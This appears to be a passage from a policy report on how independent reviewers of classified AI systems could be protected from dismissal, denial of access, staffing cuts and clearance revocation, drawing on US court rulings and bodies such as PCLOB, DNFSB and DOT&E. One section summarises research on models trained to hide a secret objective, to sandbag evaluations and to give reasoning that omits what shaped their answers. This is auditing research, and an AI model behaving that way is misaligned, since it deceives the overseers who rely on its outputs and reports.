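Chief Justice John Roberts began his argument with the Constitution, which gives the executive power to one president. The president cannot do all the work alone, so other officers use his power on his behalf. Voters can hold him responsible for those officers only if he controls them, and Roberts thought a president could not control people he could not dismiss. The Constitution does not mention a power of removal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* explains, so Roberts inferred it from the structure of the government and from a decision of the first Congress in 1789. He added that an agency shielded from the president often becomes more dependent on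 Congress, so it is not free of politics.

*Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision, had upheld the same limit on firing FTC commissioners, reasoning that the FTC mainly helped Congress and the courts and did not use executive power. Roberts wrote that this was a fiction even in 1935. Today's FTC makes binding rules, issues orders to companies and sues them for large penalties. Roberts kept the idea that an agency without executive power might be different, and overruled whatever else remained of the decision.

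Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that Congress and presidents had built dozens of agencies in reliance on the 1935 decision. She agreed that accountability to the president matters, but thought the Constitution also leaves room for stability and impartiality. She thought elected politicians should decide how to balance accountability with these other values. The president already had other ways to influence the FTC, including through its chair and budget, and could still dismiss a commissioner who performed badly.

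Sotomayor also explained how dismissal at will undermines other safeguards. A law may require members from both parties, but the president can fire everyone from the opposing party. He can also cut short a long fixed term, or fire every commissioner except the chair. The first two had already happened to PCLOB's members.

The majority's argument about accountability is weaker when the work is secret. Voters can read a disputed rule and decide whether they approve of a president firing an FTC commissioner over it, but if he fires a reviewer over a classified finding about an AI system, they may know only that she has gone. Members of Congress with access to the finding could still object, but they could not tell the public everything they knew.

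### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court voted five to four to block Trump from dismissing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before she took office. The law allows him to remove a governor only "for cause".

The Supreme Court held that the for-cause limit on removing Federal Reserve governors is constitutional and that the president must give a governor notice and a hearing before dismissing her, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Courts can also review a dismissal and keep the governor in office during the review. LeBlanc and Felten, by contrast, have had to wait out of office. The justices did not settle what counts as cause, so a later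 attempt to remove a governor might succeed, according to Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*.

The exception rests on history. Roberts noted in *Slaughter* that the First and Second Banks of the United States influenced monetary policy without full presidential control, and that the Federal Reserve follows in that tradition. Sotomayor reasonably asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy. But an AI reviewer has no comparable early predecessor, so under current law it probably could not use this exception.

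A hearing requirement would be especially useful to a reviewer who handles secrets. If the president accused her of mishandling a classified file, the public could not examine the evidence, but she could answer the accusation in a closed hearing before she lost her post. She would first need a valid limit on dismissal, which *Slaughter* makes hard to get.

### Two imagined AI reviewers

The most promising route for an AI reviewer is the other exception in *Slaughter*. Roberts wrote that an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" need not be subject to presidential removal, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. He later noted that the Supreme Court had once described powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as an aid to Congress. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join that passage, so it has five votes instead of six.

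Suppose Congress creates a five-member testing board and clearly states that the president can dismiss members only for misconduct. Developers volunteer their models, and the board tests them against classified answer keys and reports to Congress, but it cannot order anyone to do anything. This board would have a good claim to the exception, particularly if Congress placed it outside the executive branch.

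Small changes to the design could weaken the claim. If the board could force a developer to hand over a model, a court might decide that it was using executive power. Roberts describes investigative powers as "quintessentially executive" elsewhere in the opinion, and says an agency uses executive power when it carries out the law against private parties. Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies that the ruling may bring under presidential control. Placing the testing board in the executive branch, as Congress did with PCLOB, would create another difficulty, because Roberts writes that Congress may not "foist" independent agencies on the president.

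If a second board could also delay a model's release until the model passed, its orders would bind private companies, much as the FTC's do, so the limit on dismissal would almost certainly be invalid. The board would probably keep its power to delay releases, because the Court has usually struck out an invalid limit on dismissal and left the rest of the statute in force.

Congress would then have created a power to block AI models and put it under the president's control. If the board blocked a model from a company he favoured, he could dismiss the members who had voted to block it. A board he controlled might also be harsh towards a company he disliked. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, raised a similar concern about other agencies, warning that the president now controls all their powers and could use several at once against a business out of favour.

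Congress could have a protected board test the models and report its findings, and have a separate official, whom the president could dismiss, decide on releases. The president would still have the final decision but could not fire the testers because he disliked their findings. Members of Congress could then compare the findings with the decision, if they were allowed to see both.

### Does more power mean less protection?

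Judging by the two imagined boards, reviewers lose protection from dismissal as they gain power. This has been roughly true in the United States since *Slaughter*, but the Federal Reserve is a large exception, because it has far more influence over the economy than an advisory board does and its governors are still better protected.

PCLOB also shows that having little power does not guarantee a reviewer protection from dismissal. The board cannot issue its own subpoenas and must ask the Attorney General to issue them, yet its members lost their posts because Congress had not clearly limited dismissal. The *Slaughter* exception may allow Congress to protect a weak reviewer, but Congress must write that protection into the law. Even then, a court might question whether PCLOB is weak enough to qualify, since it also coordinates some work of privacy officers in other agencies.

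In Britain, by contrast, the reviewers with more power also have more protection from dismissal. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner and the other judges in his office must approve many surveillance warrants before they take effect, so they can block the executive. They also have the strongest protection in the table above. The terrorism reviewer can only report and recommend, and his statute gives him no protection from dismissal. So the American trade-off between power and protection comes from the Supreme Court's reading of one constitution. A British AI reviewer could have both strong protection and the power to block a release if Parliament chose to provide them, although a later Parliament could take them away.

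American law also offers a milder safeguard. The statute governing DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, lets the president remove its director but requires him to give Congress his reasons, which makes an embarrassing dismissal harder to hide. This protects a reviewer of classified AI systems less if the reasons are secret, because only some members of Congress could then judge them.

### Disabling a board by leaving seats empty

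A president can also weaken a board by leaving seats empty. PCLOB has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Suppose it starts with a full board and evenly spaced six-year terms, so that one term ends about every 14 months. If the president nominates nobody, the board falls to two members after about 43 months, within one 48-month presidential term. If every member stays for the extra year that the law allows, the board keeps its quorum for about 55 months. The extra year makes members a little less secure, but it could keep the board working until the next president takes office.

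PCLOB has lacked a quorum under presidents of both parties. Congress rebuilt the board in 2007, but the new board had no members until 2012. It lost its quorum in early 2017 and did not regain it until late 2018.

The dismissals of January 2025 had the same result much faster, leaving Beth Williams as the only member. Without a quorum, PCLOB cannot adopt findings or issue reports as a board, although a remaining member can still speak for herself. The loss also affects courts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that judges have repeatedly relied on the board's reports in surveillance cases, where much of the underlying material is classified. In one case, an appeals court agreed with the board that the government had misread the law it used to justify collecting telephone records in bulk. A statement from one member would carry less weight than a report approved by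 members from both parties.

DNFSB, the nuclear safety board, also has five seats and a quorum of three. Its terms are five years, so under the same assumptions it would lose its quorum after three years without new appointments. It lost its quorum in January 2025 and shrank to one member later that year.

Congress allowed the board's remaining leadership to carry on its functions for up to a year after the board loses a quorum. After that, the board can no longer issue formal recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, which are its main way of pressing the department to fix a hazard. Its engineers and resident inspectors can still examine sites and record what they find. The department has also been in dispute with the board over access.

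This would be a serious problem for an AI reviewer, because the staff might still test every new model but nobody would have the authority to adopt the results. A grace period like DNFSB's would help with a short gap. Congress could also let the remaining members publish findings under their own names, stating clearly that the board had not approved them.

An office with one reviewer avoids the quorum problems of a board, but its work stops completely when the reviewer leaves. Britain had no terrorism reviewer for about seven months after Max Hill left in October 2018 to become chief prosecutor, and Parliament passed a new counter-terrorism act during that gap, in February 2019. In Australia, the government proposed abolishing the monitor's post in 2014 and left it empty for several months after the first monitor's term ended, then changed its mind and appointed a successor. Australia's strict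 rules on dismissal did not prevent the vacancy because they protect only a sitting monitor.

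## How the reviewer gets to see secrets and models

A reviewer with job security still needs access to the evidence. Some reviewers have a legal right to it because an act requires the agency to hand it over. Others depend on consent, so the agency or company can stop sharing when a review becomes awkward. UK AISI and CAISI both test models with the companies' consent.

A legal right to access puts the reviewer in a stronger position, but an agency can weaken that right by delaying or by reading the law narrowly. An example is the long dispute between the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) and the Energy Department, which owns the sites the board reviews. The dispute is closely analogous to AI review because the board's engineers need classified technical details from a department that has production targets to meet.

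### "Prompt and unfettered access"

The board's statute requires the Secretary of Energy to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information that the board considers necessary for its work (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2023). The Secretary can refuse information only to a person who lacks a suitable clearance or who doesn't need it for their duties.

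The board can also issue subpoenas that courts can enforce, station inspectors at the sites, and set binding reporting requirements for the Secretary. If the Secretary denies a written request, he must notify the board in writing. Twice a year, the board and the Secretary must each report any such denials to the defence committees in Congress, and the Secretary must give the reasons. But the statute sets no deadline for answering a request for information and no penalty for wrongly refusing one.

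### Order 140.1 and the 2022 memorandum

Until December 2019 the statute provided only for "ready access", according to the U.S. Code (2023). In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which set out how its staff should deal with the board. The order replaced a manual that the department had first written with the board in 1996. For the 2018 order, the board's chairman received a draft 18 days before it was issued.

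GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the order contained several restrictions with no basis in the statute. The order repeated the duty to give the board access but left out the words "as the Board considers necessary", so the department would decide what the board needed. It let officials withhold "predecisional" material, such as drafts written before an agency makes a decision. It also exempted facilities in the lower hazard categories.

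The order defined the public as people outside the site boundaries, which excluded the sites' own workers from the board's review. Yet the department had accepted at least seven of the board's recommendations on worker safety since 1990. At Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons, officials stopped admitting the board's staff to safety deliberations the staff had long attended.

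The department had some reasonable complaints about the old manual. According to GAO, the manual said the board could accept or reject the department's plans for carrying out recommendations, a power the statute doesn't give it. The directors of the national laboratories also complained in 2017 that the board had become the de facto regulator of all the department's operations, including some unrelated to national security. But the department could have addressed these complaints without taking over the decision about what the board needs to see.

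Congress responded in December 2019 by enacting the current wording on access. It also confirmed that the board can review worker safety and see deliberative information, and that a facility's hazard category makes no difference. The department replaced its order the following June.

GAO warned that the board and the department still disagreed about the second ground for refusal. The board thought it applied to individuals, such as an engineer with no need for a particular file, while some of the department's lawyers thought it allowed broader refusals. GAO recommended a written agreement, and Congress directed the two bodies to make one. They signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022 and a supplement that June.

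### The department's case in 2026

Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board began to have trouble getting information again in October 2025. On 10 March 2026, two senior officials, James McConnell and Greg Sosson, sent the Department of Energy's field offices a memorandum on dealing with the board. The board attached the memorandum to a letter of protest to the Secretary on 29 April, so outsiders can read both documents (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

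McConnell and Sosson accepted that the department must cooperate with any work the statute authorizes. But they wrote that field staff had complained of requests beyond that, and that the department had its own duty to protect safety and the privileges of the president and the Secretary. They told staff not to give the board draft standards or other deliberative information, because it may review only standards in force. They also noted that the board has no authority over non-nuclear or non-defence facilities, and that its functions generally exclude the safety of nuclear weapons. Officials who doubted that the board had authority to make a request were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters and the lawyers.

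It is true that the board can only advise and that the statute limits its work to defence nuclear facilities. Officials also have good reason to want some privacy while drafting a rule, because they may be less frank if a critic is reading every version.

However, the board has the better reading of the statute on drafts and weapons. The statute bars the board from publishing deliberative information obtained through its right of access, which would have little purpose if the board could not obtain such information. The sentence after the weapons exclusion entitles the board to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its other work. The board's acting general counsel raised these objections on 18 March and asked to meet the department's lawyers, but they had not replied by the time of the April letter.

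The department has a stronger argument about mixed sites, such as the one in Nevada, where a single report may cover both defence nuclear facilities and others outside the board's authority. But if officials redact the parts about the other facilities, the board cannot check whether they removed something relevant. For example, one fire crew might serve both kinds of facility, so a shortage at one could affect the other.

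### One request, from January to July

The board's staff wanted to review the safety of electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at Pantex. A faulty tester could send stray electrical energy into a weapon. The staff asked for 33 documents from the plant, Sandia National Laboratories and the headquarters of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons sites.

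The review began normally. The staff held discussions at Pantex on 28 and 29 January and with Sandia on 10 February. On 11 March, the day after the memorandum, NNSA paused its support while it considered whether the review was within the board's authority.

On 29 April the board took the matter to the Secretary by letter, asking him to provide a plan for granting this and 11 other staff requests within 30 days, or to deny them formally. He didn't reply. On 10 July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported to Congress that it had been unable to carry out the review. By then NNSA had been considering the question of authority for four months, and nobody had refused the request.

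Officials narrowed or refused other requests:

| Request | What officials did | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on the Pantex testers | Cooperated, then paused on 11 March | No decision |
| Regular reports on the Nevada site | Stopped sending them on 29 January without notice, then resumed with redactions after a new request | Counted by the board as denied |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 weapons site | Stopped sending them on 26 March because they contained deliberative information | Refused on 13 April |
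| List of regulations that the department might let expire | Neither sent it nor refused | Overtaken by a new rule in May |

The board counted eight explicit denials in the first half of 2026. In one, NNSA withheld the technical reviews behind its decision to permanently exempt two Pantex projects from basic nuclear safety rules, on the grounds that the reviews were internal documents. Withholding them was harder to justify than withholding a draft, because NNSA had already approved the exemptions and the board wanted to check the reasons.

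The board listed another 17 overdue items as "constructive denials", meaning delays so long that they amounted to refusals. It called the access problems the most significant in its history. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) reported that the department did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In late November, Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

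### How delay replaces refusal

The safeguards against refusal apply only when the Secretary denies a written request. His officials can keep information from a reviewer by leaving the request under review, and the Secretary then has no denial to explain. In January 2026 the board had to tell Congress that the department had not formally denied any of its requests, even though some answers were months late.

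The board's staff asked for the list of expiring regulations by 18 December 2025 because some of the regulations might affect nuclear safety. In late May 2026, the department issued a rule that added expiry provisions to several of its regulations. The board could still criticize the rule, but because of the delay it had lost the chance to advise while officials were choosing which regulations to include.

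Some delays come from bad procedures. GAO found that NNSA's office at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina made five senior managers review every document before it went to the board's headquarters. The department's environmental office at the same site let contractors reply directly. NNSA's median response time rose more, even though it received only about 550 requests between January 2017 and July 2020 and the environmental office received about 3,700. At Los Alamos, NNSA's procedure was simpler and faster than the environmental office's.

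Taking these delays to the Secretary worked in 2020. The board wrote to him in January and May about 15 late requests at the two sites, and officials supplied most of the information soon afterwards. The statute's wording on access has not changed since then, so the same step probably failed in 2026 more because of the department's leaders than because of the law. A reviewer of AI could face the same change after an election or a new appointment. A fixed deadline, after which silence counted as a refusal, would at least force the department to explain itself.

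The board still has some access. After a fire at Savannah River on 28 October 2026, it reported that an extinguishing system had failed and that some first responders lacked the badges needed to get through security, according to La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab*. The board has resident inspectors at that site, and a fire is hard to hide from them. A department can more easily withhold drafts and schedules from inspectors and keep them out of planning meetings, even though a warning at that stage could prevent an accident.

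### What the other reviewers can demand

PCLOB's statute entitles it to relevant records from executive agencies, including classified records, but not to information about covert action. If an agency unreasonably refuses, the board takes the matter to the agency's head, who must ensure that the board gets what it needs but may also be the person who approved the refusal.

When PCLOB wants a subpoena for a company's information, the Attorney General has 30 days to issue it or explain in writing why not, and must report any refusal to the judiciary committees in Congress. The deadline is useful, but the decision still belongs to a member of the president's cabinet.

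Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 gives the terrorism reviewer no right to information. He sees secret files because ministers and agencies let him, a long-standing practice that they could end without breaking the act. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner has a legal right to information under section 235 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Officials must give him every document he requires for his work, and they must also help him, which can include giving him access to their equipment and systems. The same duty applies to telecommunications companies that come under the act, so Parliament has already given one reviewer of secret work a right to inspect private companies' systems.

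Under its 2019 act, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency is entitled to receive, "in a timely manner", any information that a federal department holds except cabinet confidences. This includes legally privileged advice. The committee of parliamentarians has a weaker right, because a minister can withhold certain operational secrets if he thinks sharing them would harm national security, though he must give the committee his reasons. Neither body has a general right to inspect an AI company.

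### What access to an AI model means

These rights were mostly designed for files, meetings and buildings. A reviewer of an AI model may need six kinds of access, each of which lets the reviewer answer questions that the easier kinds do not. The example here is again the hypothetical reviewer of a defence ministry's model for sorting intelligence reports.

She starts with queries, which let her estimate how often the model misses an urgent report but may not show her why.

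Next she could read the model's internal reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer and that companies often hide or summarize. It might show that the model treats short reports as routine. But this text can leave out things that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

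With the weights, the reviewer could examine the calculations inside the model instead of relying on its description of itself. She could also retrain a copy to check for abilities it didn't show in the test. This work takes specialist skill and a lot of computing power. The developer will also worry about theft, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

The training data could explain where a fault came from. For example, the analysts who labelled the training examples may have marked most short reports as routine. Training sets are enormous, so the reviewer would need tools to search them as well as permission to see them.

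Deployment logs record what the model did in real use. The reviewer might find that it missed urgent reports more often at night, when they arrived in a different format, or that analysts had stopped reading anything the model marked as routine. Testing the model alone would not reveal the analysts' habit. The logs may also be the most sensitive evidence, since they contain live intelligence.

Finally, she needs access to the version of the model that the ministry uses. Developers and agencies can adapt a model for classified work by retraining it, changing its instructions or connecting it to secret databases. When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for US national security agencies in 2025, it said that they refused less often when dealing with classified material. The reviewer might therefore learn little about the adapted version from a safety test of the public one. The adapted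 version may run only on a classified network, where even the developer's staff need permission to examine it.

### A search for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that compared what teams could discover with different kinds of access. The researchers gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The teams knew that something might be wrong with the model, but not what.

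The researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws, and held back a few as a check. The model exploited the held-back flaws too, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits. They also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

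Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective within the three days allowed. They searched the training documents, tried to provoke odd behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This experiment supports giving reviewers more than ordinary access to a model, but it was small. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. The researchers had also planted the aim through documents that a team could find by searching. A real model might acquire a bad aim without any such documents in its training data.

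In later experiments, access to internal tools did not guarantee success. In 2025 Anthropic researchers let AI agents play the same game. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) further weakened the case for internal access in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that only queried the model, although tools for examining the internals sometimes helped. This may be because the behaviours showed up in the models' answers, so good questions could bring them out.

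Questioning a model may not reveal an ability that it hides well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute experiment in which one team trained some models to underperform on purpose and a second team tried to identify them. The second team could not identify them reliably, even though it could examine the models' internals. Queries failed because the models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Retraining models on correct answers brought out hidden abilities better, but it could also improve honest models, which made it hard to tell which models had been underperforming on purpose.

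A reviewer should have the model's weights and permission to retrain a copy, because some tests are impossible without them. She also needs enough time and skilled staff to use this access. An agency that gives its reviewer full access for two days may learn less than one that gives good query access for two months.

### When a company holds the evidence

Most of the access rights above apply only to government agencies. If the ministry in the example rents its model, a law requiring it to hand over everything it holds would not help the reviewer get the developer's weights, training data or test records.

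Contractors run most of the nuclear sites that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees. The board's statute requires them to give it the same prompt access that the Department of Energy must give, but only as far as their contracts provide or they consent. A government buying AI could likewise use the contract to require the developer to give a named reviewer access to the model and its training records. It would have to include this requirement before signing, while it still had the most bargaining power.

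Contract terms can also lag behind policy. In January 2020, nearly two years after Order 140.1, one contractor at the Hanford nuclear site told GAO that it was still working under the old manual because its contract had not changed. After the order, contractors elsewhere were unsure whether they could speak to the board's staff without an official present. An AI company's engineers would need clear permission to talk to a reviewer, particularly if the company had promised the agency that it would keep the work secret.

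If a company sells nothing to the government, there is no contract that can require it to give a reviewer access to its models, so the reviewer needs either the company's consent or a law that applies to companies directly. One such law is the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it (Article 92). But the act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not provide access to the ministry's model.

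When the ministry has the logs and the developer has the weights, each can blame the other for refusing the reviewer access, and she cannot trace a failure in use to its cause inside the model. She needs a right to demand access from each of them, and a secure place to examine the logs and the model together.

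## Staff, security clearances and money

A reviewer with a legal right to see classified information still needs staff who can understand it, security clearances for them, and money to pay them. The executive usually controls all three, so it can weaken a reviewer without dismissing her or denying her any files. The clearest recent example is DOT&E, the Pentagon office that checks whether weapons work. Its work closely resembles an AI reviewer's, and some of the systems it reviews contain AI.

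### DOT&E and its work on AI

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests, according to a 2026 letter from Senator Warren's office to the Defense Secretary. The armed services run the tests. DOT&E approves their test plans for major weapons, judges whether the testing was good enough, and reports to the Defense Secretary and Congress on how each weapon performed. "Action officers", who assess individual weapons programmes, do most of this work.

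In December 2024 the office issued the Department of Defense's rules for testing military systems that use AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Testers must keep a set of test data that shares no examples with the developer's data and that the developer never sees. The set should include unfamiliar conditions. For a model that identifies vehicles in drone footage, these might be snow and smoke that the training footage lacked. Testers also examine the model as part of the whole system, including the people who operate it.

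The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, until methods for testing it mature, so testers had no procedure in the manual for a frontier language model. But the office was investing in the subject. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) lists as sponsors the office's chief scientist, its adviser on software and AI, and the acting head of its emerging technologies directorate.

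### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, with no more than one senior executive. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended all contractor support within seven days and returned civilians on loan from the armed services.

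Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that no statute required and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he described a broader policy to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times. This meant accepting more failures in weapons programmes so that troops got new equipment sooner. A government can reasonably make that choice, but it then has a greater need for someone to tell it which weapons are failing.

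Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) reported another reason for the cuts, citing several unnamed sources. They said senior leaders were frustrated by the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project. Officials worried that oversight would slow the project and raise its cost. The same sources also mentioned long-standing tension between the office and the armed services. The evidence about motive is therefore thin. But even if the sources are wrong, staff in similar offices could see that the cuts came soon after an unwelcome decision, and might be more cautious as a result.

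Reports of the size of the cut range from about half to three-quarters, because they count different things:

| What the figure counts | Before the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts, filled or vacant | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Authorised civilian posts with someone in them | 106 | No figure published |
| People in the office, civilian and military | 94 (82 civilian, 12 military) | 46 planned |

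The figure of 106 comes from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), and the figure of 94 comes from Military Times. Neither outlet explains why one counts 24 more civilians than the other. Authorised civilian posts fell by 76 per cent, close to the 74 per cent staff cut that Senator Warren's office and Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) report.

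The office sent out six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025 but regained 15 civilian posts by September. According to staffing data in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the team that assesses cybersecurity went from 10 posts to 5 and back to 9, while the land warfare team went from 19 to 4 and regained only one. The office abolished the directorate for emerging technologies that had helped to sponsor the AI research, but it still finished a report for a Senate committee that year on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

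### What the remaining staff could do

The office's oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, then shrank from 265 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. Some of the 92 programmes no longer needed a reviewer because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. DOT&E decided that oversight of others was no longer necessary. In *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, the Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group, counts 99 removals, including operational testing of the Army's new rifle.

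Each person had more to do, even though the list of programmes was shorter. The office had about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian post before the order and 3.8 in September 2025, after it had regained the 15 posts. These ratios are rough because some posts are administrative and the count excludes military staff and contractors.

Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields such as electronic warfare, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months because Hegseth's order had stopped work by the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit contractor that kept the data. The office lost some of its secure rooms too, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. A similar loss could stop a reviewer of classified AI, because even an engineer with a clearance and a legal right to the logs can't read them without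 a secure room and an approved computer.

Hegseth's order also eliminated the posts of the office's deputy directors, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals when they dealt with the armed services. Action officers with no supervisory rank took on the deputies' work alongside their own. An official at that level will find it harder to tell a general that his programme isn't ready.

The action officers said the cuts had raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented flaws. GAO's report of 30 June 2026 identified no weapon in which this had happened. The officers had lost colleagues and had an interest in getting them back, though the staffing figures support what they said about workload. The lack of a confirmed failure after one year is only mildly reassuring, because weapons take years to reach troops and DOT&E is the office most likely to document their flaws.

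The remaining staff still reported bad results. In fiscal year 2025 the office judged whether 11 systems were effective in combat conditions and found only four fully effective, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). This is consistent with the acting director's written claim that the office had kept its objectivity and independence. But over the previous nine years the office had reached such a verdict on about 19 systems a year. A smaller staff will examine fewer systems, even though it can be just as honest about those it does examine. The cuts may not explain much of this drop, however, because the order came eight months into the fiscal year and some early tests produced too little data for a verdict.

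PCLOB had little capacity even when it still had a quorum. At the end of 2023, it had 25 staff and a budget of $12.3 million, slightly more than CAISI gets to test AI models. It had only one technologist. If that person had left or lost their clearance, the board would have had no technical specialist until it found a replacement and got them cleared.

### How someone gets a clearance

An American expert cannot apply for a security clearance on her own. A federal agency, or a company approved for classified work, has to sponsor her for a particular job that requires one. She then completes a long questionnaire about her finances, foreign contacts, drug use and past jobs. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check her answers and interview people who know her.

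Officials called adjudicators use government-wide guidelines to decide whether an applicant is an acceptable risk. A secret clearance usually takes a few months and a top-secret one often takes more than half a year, so an engineer who joins a reviewing organization in January might not see a classified log until autumn. Some people get interim access sooner, though often not to the most sensitive material.

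A reviewer with a security clearance can see a classified file only if the agency that holds it agrees that she needs it for her work. Information about intelligence sources and special weapons programmes requires separate approval. The Energy Department runs its own clearance system for nuclear weapons information, so a reviewer with a Pentagon clearance may need further approval before she can grade an AI model's answers about a nuclear device.

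Security clearance rules affect AI reviewers more than most organizations, because many AI researchers were born abroad or have close foreign ties. An American clearance normally requires U.S. citizenship, and adjudicators look carefully at relatives and business interests in other countries. They have good reason to, since foreign intelligence services would like to recruit people with access to frontier models and state secrets. But the reviewer may have to turn down the best-qualified candidate as a result.

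After granting a clearance, the government keeps checking the holder for new risks. The agency can suspend access while it investigates, and can later revoke the clearance. A 1995 executive order normally gives the holder a written explanation, a chance to reply and an appeal within the executive branch. The head of the agency can withhold these protections on national security grounds.

The reviewed agency may control the clearances of the people reviewing it. PCLOB's statute requires agencies to cooperate in clearing its members and staff "expeditiously", but only "to the extent possible" under existing procedures. Members of Congress and federal judges can receive classified information because of their office, but their staff need clearances. An AI safety review body would be more independent if an agency it does not review sponsored its staff's clearances and each clearance decision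 had a deadline.

### Can a court restore a clearance?

American courts have long been reluctant to review clearance decisions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a worker at a submarine base had lost his job because the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not decide whether the denial was justified. The justices reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, and that outsiders are badly placed to judge how much risk an agency should accept.

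The Court wrote in *Egan* that courts should stay out of such matters unless Congress "specifically has provided otherwise", so Congress could at least try to give a reviewer an outside appeal. *Egan* also did not involve a claim that the government had violated someone's constitutional rights, so it left open whether courts can hear such claims, including Mark Zaid's.

Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, had held security clearances for over two decades. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of Zaid and 14 other people (Cappelletti, 2025, *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*). Zaid sued. At a hearing that June, Judge Amir Ali tested the government's position by asking about a hypothetical president who revoked lawyers' clearances because they were Catholic (Law360, *ZAID v. EXECUTIVE OFFICE OF THE PRESIDENT et al*).

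On 23 December 2025, Ali ruled that the order could not apply to Zaid. He called it "retribution" against a lawyer for representing clients who had complained about the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance (Correct)* (2025).

The Justice Department appealed, arguing in February 2026 that the Constitution leaves decisions about access to secrets to the executive and that judges may not second-guess them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026). The argument has some force, because a judge who orders an agency to trust someone does not have to deal with the consequences of a leak. But a court does not need to judge how risky someone is to consider whether the president was punishing him for his clients. Zaid's lawyer told the appeals court in May that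 the Constitution also limits the president (Law & Crime's *'A blank check for forbidden government retaliation'*). The court appears not to have ruled since.

A win for Zaid would be of limited help to an AI reviewer, because he could point to a presidential order that named him. An agency that wanted to get rid of an awkward reviewer could cite a foreign contact or a mishandled file, and *Egan* would make it hard for her to challenge that judgement. *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (Foretek, 2026) also reports that the government told Ali in January it would restore Zaid's clearance, but left open revoking it again for new reasons.

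By then, Zaid had waited more than nine months, which would be over a quarter of a three-year term. A reviewer with strong protection from dismissal would keep her title and salary during such a wait but could not do the classified part of her job. A statute could address this by treating the loss of her clearance like a dismissal, with notice, reasons and a closed hearing before independent judges. The executive would probably challenge that as unconstitutional, using the argument it made against Zaid.

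### Staff on loan from the agencies under review

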